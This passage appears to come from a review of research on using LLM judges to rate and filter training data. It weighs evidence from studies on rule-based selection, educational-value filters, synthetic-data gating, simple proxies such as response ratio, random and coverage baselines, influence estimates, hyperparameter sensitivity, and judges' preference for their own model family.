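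| Judge without rules | 42.6 | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| QuRating's four attributes | 42.8 | 47.7 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 43.1 |
| All 50 rules | 42.7 | 51.0 | 29.6 | 38.5 | 45.8 |
| 10 random rules | 42.8 | 51.7 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| 10 dissimilar rules | 43.2 | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

The dissimilar rules produced the best student in every column, beating ten random rules by 0.4 to 2.6 points. In three of the five columns, using all 50 rules did slightly worse than having the judge rate texts without rules, so adding criteria does not always help.

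The two largest gains over random selection are less impressive than they look. The film-review test asks whether a review is positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%, and selection raised the student's score from below that level to slightly above it. In code, training on random web text made Llama 3 worse, and much of the ten-point lead comes from avoiding that damage. Llama 3 trained on the selected data scored only 3.2 points higher than it did before this training.

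The size of these effects is also puzzling because the selection was so mild. The probability of choosing a text is proportional to exp(v), where v is its average mark, between 0 and 1, so even a text marked 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a text marked 0. If the average marks have a standard deviation of 0.15, this selection raises the mean mark by only about 0.02. Random selection and selection by the rules should therefore have produced fairly similar training sets. Li and colleagues averaged three trials for the methods that choose texts or rules at random, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

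### What the judge adds to other filters

Developers usually run filters that need little compute before a language model judge scores the data. If they then compare the finished dataset with raw text, the judge's apparent effect includes the filters' gains. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) partly separate the two effects in *From Data to Device*. They built ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters that can run on a phone.

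The researchers first used filters that need little compute to remove web pages with, for example, too few ordinary words, too many repeated lines or too much profanity. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters then rated 1.4 million of the remaining documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, using a German prompt modelled on FineWeb-Edu's. The researchers trained a distilled scorer on these ratings and used it to score the rest. To choose a cut-off score, they trained six models on 20 billion tokens each and compared the models' average results on German versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU.

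| Training data | Share of the filtered text (words) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that the cheap filters rejected | n/a | Worst |
| All text that passed the cheap filters | 100% | Better |
| Educational value of at least 1 | 48% | No further gain |
| Educational value of at least 2 | 17% | Better again |
| Educational value of at least 3 | 4% | No further gain |
| Rewritten pages that had scored 1.5 to 2 | n/a | About the same as for at least 2 |

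Only the step from 1 to 2 made a visible difference. Removing the lower half of the text had no visible effect, and neither did going from the top 17% to the top 4%. Gold and colleagues present these results as curves and give no figures for the differences, so a small gain at the other steps could have gone unnoticed.

The judge clearly improved on the low-compute filters alone, since the models trained on text scoring 2 or more beat the one trained on everything that passed those filters. The filters' own contribution is harder to measure. The experiment compares the pages they kept with the pages they rejected, which exaggerates their effect because a developer without them would train on both. In one crawl, however, rejected pages would have made up most of the combined data, because the whole-document filter removed 77% of the pages that reached it.

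Qwen3-8B produced the synthetic data in the last row by rewriting pages that scored just below the cut-off into textbook chapters or blog posts. The rewritten pages were as useful as pages with higher scores, which suggests that rewriting can improve mediocre text. But no model was trained on the original pages, and pages scoring 1.5 to 2 may already have been nearly as good as those just above the cut-off.

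*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on filtering synthetic data. The researchers had three Qwen3 models write fact-based questions and answers about 1,500 passages from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Each model produced about 8,000 samples, and the researchers deliberately spoiled roughly 20% of them, for example by making the answer contradict the passage.

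Two LLM judges then filtered the samples. The first checked whether the passage supported the answer, and the second rated qualities such as helpfulness without seeing the passage. A 4-billion-parameter student model trained on each version of the data and answered 1,400 new questions. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

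| Filter | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.558 | 0.573 |
| Support judge only | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| Helpfulness judge only | 0.537 | 0.560 | 0.567 |
| Both judges | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.576 |
| Both judges, with repair of rejected samples | 0.538 | 0.560 | 0.559 |

In a companion paper on CuratorKIT, their library for this kind of filtering, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report the gains from both judges as 3.1% for the smallest generator and 0.5% for each of the others. These are relative changes, so the 3.1% gain is 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. Without filtering, moving from the smallest generator to the largest raised ROUGE-L by 9.7%, three times the gain from filtering the smallest generator's data.

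The two smaller gains are probably noise. Each is 0.003, and if ROUGE-L varies between answers with a standard deviation of about 0.25, an average over 1,400 answers has a standard error of about 0.007. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say that such differences may be noise. They suggest that about 3,000 training samples per condition were enough to remove the differences between filters, and that the choice of filter might matter more with smaller training sets.

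Removing the samples with planted errors does not seem to explain the larger gain. With the smallest generator, the 14-billion-parameter judge caught only 17% to 27% of each type of planted error. With the larger generators, it caught over 80% of the contradictions, yet the students hardly improved. The gain may instead have come from removing mistakes that the smallest generator made unprompted and the larger ones made less often.

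The results for the separate judges also suggest that a more accurate judge is not necessarily more useful. On a benchmark of dialogues with known factual support, the support judge, which was given the source passage, identified supported answers with an F1 of up to 0.61, while the helpfulness judge reached at most 0.29. But with the smallest generator, either judge alone produced the same gain. The comparison slightly favours the support judge, because its student trained on 5,000 samples and the others on about 3,000.

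Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that both judges are necessary because each rejected many samples that the other accepted. Both are needed to catch errors, but the training results don't show that both are needed to train the student. With the smallest generator, adding the second judge improved the result by only 0.002 over using the first alone.

Their repair procedure also tests whether samples with passing scores are useful for training. The generator retries rejected samples with a different prompt or temperature, or rewrites the answers to address the judge's criticism. This increased the number of accepted samples by 42%, and the repaired samples met the same thresholds as those that passed at the first attempt. But with the largest generator, the student scored 0.559 when trained on the repaired set, compared with 0.573 when trained on unfiltered data.

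## Simple rules, random choice and other explanations for the gains

A student trained on the highest-scored samples may beat one trained on random samples because high-scoring samples tend to share some simpler property, such as length. On one of the two pools in the Deita experiments, choosing the longest responses worked almost as well as using the quality scorer.

### The share of a sample that is answer

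Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures of instruction data. Total length is the number of tokens in a sample, and response ratio is the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt. Semantic density is higher when the answer uses rarer words. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer.

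For each measure, the researchers sorted the samples by score and split them into three bins with equal numbers of tokens. They fine-tuned a separate model on each bin, using two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two collections of language tasks (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 runs. They then measured each model's perplexity on validation data and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade its answers to 100 validation questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

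Response ratio was the most consistent predictor of perplexity. Perplexity differed far less clearly between the grade bins, whose confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle alignment bin did best. This may be because the samples with the highest response ratios fell in different alignment bins in the two datasets. In Natural Instructions, 49% of them were in the top bin, while in FLAN only 20% were in the top bin and 49% were in the middle one.

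To separate the two measures, Necula and colleagues ran a cross-ablation. They deleted the top response-ratio bin, sorted the remaining samples by alignment into three new bins, and trained on each. Then they did the reverse, deleting the top alignment bin and sorting by response ratio. If alignment were only a proxy for response ratio, deleting the top response-ratio bin should change the alignment results a lot, while deleting the top alignment bin should hardly change the response-ratio results.

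That is roughly what happened with Qwen on FLAN. Removing the high-ratio samples eliminated the middle alignment bin's advantage, while removing the high-alignment samples barely changed the response-ratio results. High-ratio samples therefore explain much of alignment's odd behaviour on FLAN, but not all of its effect, because without them the top alignment bin gave the best results of the three.

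The training sets also have very different numbers of answer tokens, despite their equal total token counts. In FLAN, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5 in the top response-ratio bin, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other two bins. Judging by these medians, answers make up about 36% of the tokens in the top bin and 3% in the others. A student learns mostly from predicting the answers, so the student trained on the top bin had over ten times as many answer tokens to learn from. The comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed token budget, but it doesn't show that high-ratio samples teach more per answer token.

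The bins also contain different tasks. A high-ratio sample might be a request to write a positive restaurant review, and a low-ratio one might be a request to judge whether a given review is positive. A developer who kept only samples with high response ratios would lose most of the classification tasks. Each result also comes from a single run on a tenth of the data.

Claude Sonnet 5 graded the finished models' answers in this study, but no language model rated the training samples. A judge might well give one-word answers low marks for helpfulness, and its ratings would then overlap with response ratio, as alignment did. To check, a developer could delete the high-ratio samples and test whether the ratings still separate good training data from bad.

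### Random samples and coverage

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five scores that are meant to find difficult samples, on the theory that a model learns more from them:

- perplexity
- the model's average confidence in the correct answer during training
- how much that confidence varies
- how much the model's gradients vary
- how much the question helps a model to predict the answer

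All five come from the predictions or gradients of the model being trained, not from a prompted model, so the results are only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. They attribute this to coverage. The hardest questions may all be of a few kinds, whereas a random sample contains every common kind in about the right proportion.

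They measured coverage much as MAUVE compares texts, using each embedding cluster's share of the full data (P) and of the selected subset (Q). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A JSD of 0 means the shares are identical. If the data divide equally between two clusters and the subset divides 80/20, the JSD is 0.05. If the whole subset comes from one cluster, the JSD is 0.22.

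Random subsets had the lowest average divergence from the full data for every model and dataset. The Spearman correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that resembled the full data more closely tended to train better models. However, these correlations appear to pool subsets of all sizes. A subset with 75% of the data resembles the whole more than one with 1% does, and would probably train a better model just because it is larger. The correlation could therefore be strongly negative even if coverage made no difference.

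Pandia and colleagues tested this more directly by selecting for coverage. They divided the data into as many clusters as the number of samples they wanted, then drew one sample from each. On the multiple-choice sets, this did about as well as random selection. They also tried it on 50,000 samples from Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture that includes synthetic data. The table shows OLMo's results on MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (reasoning) and HumanEval (programming) after training on 5% or 25% of the samples.

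| Selection | MMLU, 5% | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 5% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 61.0 | 61.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Lowest confidence | 61.6 | 62.1 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Most variable confidence | 61.8 | 61.9 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Most variable gradients | 59.6 | 61.2 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| Random | 61.2 | 61.7 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
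| Coverage | 62.6 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| All samples | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Selection made little difference on MMLU and BBH. On HumanEval, random samples beat all four difficulty scores at both sizes. Coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons across five subset sizes and three tests, and its average lead over all 15 was 0.7 points. This advantage is uncertain because on HumanEval, coverage was 4.7 points behind random selection at 5% and 3.8 points ahead at 10%.

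Choosing the sample with the highest perplexity from each cluster brought no gain over choosing one at random. The same design could test LLM ratings by comparing a student trained on the highest-rated sample from each cluster with one trained on a random sample from each. Both students would see data from every cluster, so the test would measure the effect of the ratings without narrowing the data.

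### Ratings and estimated influence

Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, compared ratings with an estimate of each sample's effect on a model:

influence = validation loss before training on the sample − validation loss after one training step on it

The validation loss measures how badly the model predicts a set of correct solutions. If a step lowers the loss from 1.2000 to 1.1997, its influence is 0.0003. A negative influence means the step made the model worse.

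The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of existing code, then calculated the influence of 20,000 further samples on seven programming tests. GPT-4o rated the educational value of the same samples from 1 to 5. Up to 90% of them got a 1 or a 2, so the ratings did little to distinguish between samples. Average influence also hardly differed between ratings. It was between −0.0003 and −0.0002 for most ratings and tests, and overall it fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4. By comparison, the influence of Python samples on one Python test had a standard deviation of 0.001, about ten times the width of that range. Perplexity was no better at identifying influential samples.

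This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems, because influence estimates also have problems. The average influence was negative for nearly every language and test, even though training on billions of tokens of similar code had improved the model. The effects of single steps evidently don't add up to the effect of normal training, which averages over many samples at each step.

Influence also changes as the model learns. The Spearman correlation between estimates made after 20 billion and 40 billion tokens was 0.56, but it was only 0.26 between 20 billion and 100 billion. The estimates were more stable late in training, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 billion and 100 billion tokens. The estimates also depend on which test is used. Influence on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems in Python, had a correlation of −0.11 with influence on HumanEval's Python problems and −0.38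 with influence on HumanEval's Java version.

Xing and colleagues found that models trained on the more influential half of the samples generally outperformed those trained on the other half. But the validation problems came from the same benchmarks as the test problems, which gives influence an advantage, and the experiment did not compare either half with a random selection. Calculating influence for a whole training corpus takes too much computation, so they trained a small model to predict it. Its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the calculated estimates, and using them to choose data was no better than choosing at random.

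The researchers didn't train a model on the code that GPT-4o rated highest. Doing so would have tested the ratings without relying on influence.

### Training settings can reverse a comparison

Even a direct training experiment can give a misleading result if it uses only one combination of training settings. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) compared two sets of 1,000 samples: the human-curated LIMA and the longest samples in the synthetic Alpaca set. Llama-2-7B was trained on each set under 16 combinations of settings, with two values each for the learning rate, the schedule for changing it, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4o then compared the resulting models' answers on three collections of questions.

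The Alpaca samples won on all three collections under at least five combinations, and LIMA did under at least two, so a researcher could honestly report either dataset as better, depending on the combination used. Chance may explain some of these reversals. If the two datasets were equally good and the three collections gave independent results, LIMA would win all three under about two of the 16 combinations. The reversals would then be due more to noise than to the settings, but a single comparison would be just as unreliable.

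The training settings affect the model's quality. On one set of 180 questions, LIMA's model under the first combination of settings beat its model under the fourth by 142 to 31, with seven ties. Moon and colleagues found ten earlier papers that had trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 samples, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and batch sizes from 8 to 128. Seven of the ten used three epochs, but 15 epochs gave much better models in Moon and colleagues' own tests.

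They recommend trying several settings and comparing each dataset at its best. The Alpaca samples do slightly better in that comparison. The recommendation matters for rating experiments because highly rated samples often have longer answers, and the settings that suit them may not suit a random selection. Following it would take several training runs per selection, which would also give some idea of the noise.

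### When one model family writes, scores and grades

A different problem arises when language models also grade the students. Suppose models A and B each write a dataset, and the two datasets are equally useful. A judge from A's family rates A's dataset higher because of its style. A student trained on A's dataset picks up that style, so a judge from A's family also grades that student higher than the one trained on B's. The ratings have correctly predicted the grades, although neither dataset was better.

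This circularity is common. In the Deita experiments, OpenAI's models wrote many of the samples, provided the scores used to train the scorers, and graded the student models.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the link between the generator and the grader. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers, and the same three models then compared the students in pairs.

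The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own generator is the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own generator and 40% under the other student's, its average is 50% and its excess is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The score is the two students' mean excess. The table gives scores averaged over two sets of test questions.

| Generators, which also judge | Student: Mistral 7B | Student: Qwen2.5 14B |
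|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% is large. If the effect were the same for both students, each would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own generator and 38% of those judged by the other. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these two judges are fair, because the measure only compares them with each other and can't detect a preference they share.

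Li and colleagues ran further tests with Mistral and the data from GPT-4o and Gemini. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when models closely related to the generators (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the judging, and to 2.8% with older related models. It was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose which of two existing answers the student should prefer. This is the closest of their experiments to filtering by ratings, because the models judged the training text without writing it. It suggests that a student picks up much less of a judge's preferences from ratings alone than from written answers, although Li and colleagues didn't test filtering itself.

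Style seems to account for much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge to identify them would not reveal the leakage.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether judges favour their own answers or those of models from the same family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) covers eight models that both answered medical questions and ranked the answers. On one dataset, all eight favoured their own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. However, a model may rank its own answers higher because they are better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) allows for this by comparing judges with human labels and with six unrelated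 judges. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 percentage points but marked down those of GPT-4, an older model from the same family, by 7.0 points. *PADMÉ* (2026) reports no systematic preference among three models that evaluated AI agents, including their own runs. Compared with their accuracy on other models' runs, their accuracy on their own ranged from 9.1 points higher to 15.7 points lower.

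### Equal lengths, exact answers and unrelated judges

One way to rule out these explanations is to compare highly rated samples with random samples of the same length, but this controls only for length, not style. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines preferences between descriptions of emotions written by seven systems. A classifier identified which system had written a description 99.5% of the time. A predictor given only the identities of the two systems matched the preferred description with an F1 of 65.5, compared with 56.1 for one given only the descriptions' lengths and 66.5 for a trained judge given the descriptions themselves. On pairs of similar length, a predictor given both the systems and the lengths still did almost as well as the trained judges. A random baseline for synthetic data from several generators should therefore match the selected set in generator as well as length.

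A program can check exact answers, such as a number, a multiple-choice option or the output of code, without favoring anyone's style. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics questions, even with language models as judges. Exact answers also determined the results for QuRating's educational-value ratings and for the LLM judge that chose mathematical solutions in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so circular grading can't explain those gains. Length, coverage or the choice of generator could still explain them. Exact tests leave out much of what developers want from a chat model, such as a clear explanation.

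For open-ended answers, the grader can come from a different model family. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges and drops any from the same company as the model being tested. This prevents judges from favouring their own company's models, but it doesn't remove preferences shared by models from several companies. Chen and Zhong used judges from other families to check LENS for same-family bias, so their check left open whether such shared preferences affected the results.

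In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge favours student models trained on data from its own model family. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a dental hygiene coach, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both graded the students. If Claude favoured students trained on Claude's data, its marks should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 samples. Of 14 combinations of student and attribute, three changed significantly in that direction and six in the other, and no attribute showed the expected change for both students. The test could easily miss a real bias, though, because a student may pick up Claude's style from the first 1,000 samples, and the bias would then be present from the start and need not grow.

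Researchers can also use separate model families to write, score and grade the data. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 2 9B wrote children's stories for 343 combinations of age, moral and culture. Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 1.5 9B independently rated how well each story reflected its culture. The researchers ranked the stories within each combination by Llama's ratings, then used Yi's ratings to measure the quality of the top five, on a scale where 1 is the best possible choice. Llama's ranking scored 0.689, compared with 0.571 for a random order.

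Llama's ratings therefore contain information that also appears in an unrelated model's ratings. Both judges may still be making the same mistake, since they worked from similar rubrics and no person checked these stories. The ranking also covers only the 54% of stories that received a valid rating from both judges. Nahhas and colleagues didn't train a story-writing model on the top-ranked stories, so agreement between the judges is not yet evidence that the ratings select better training data.
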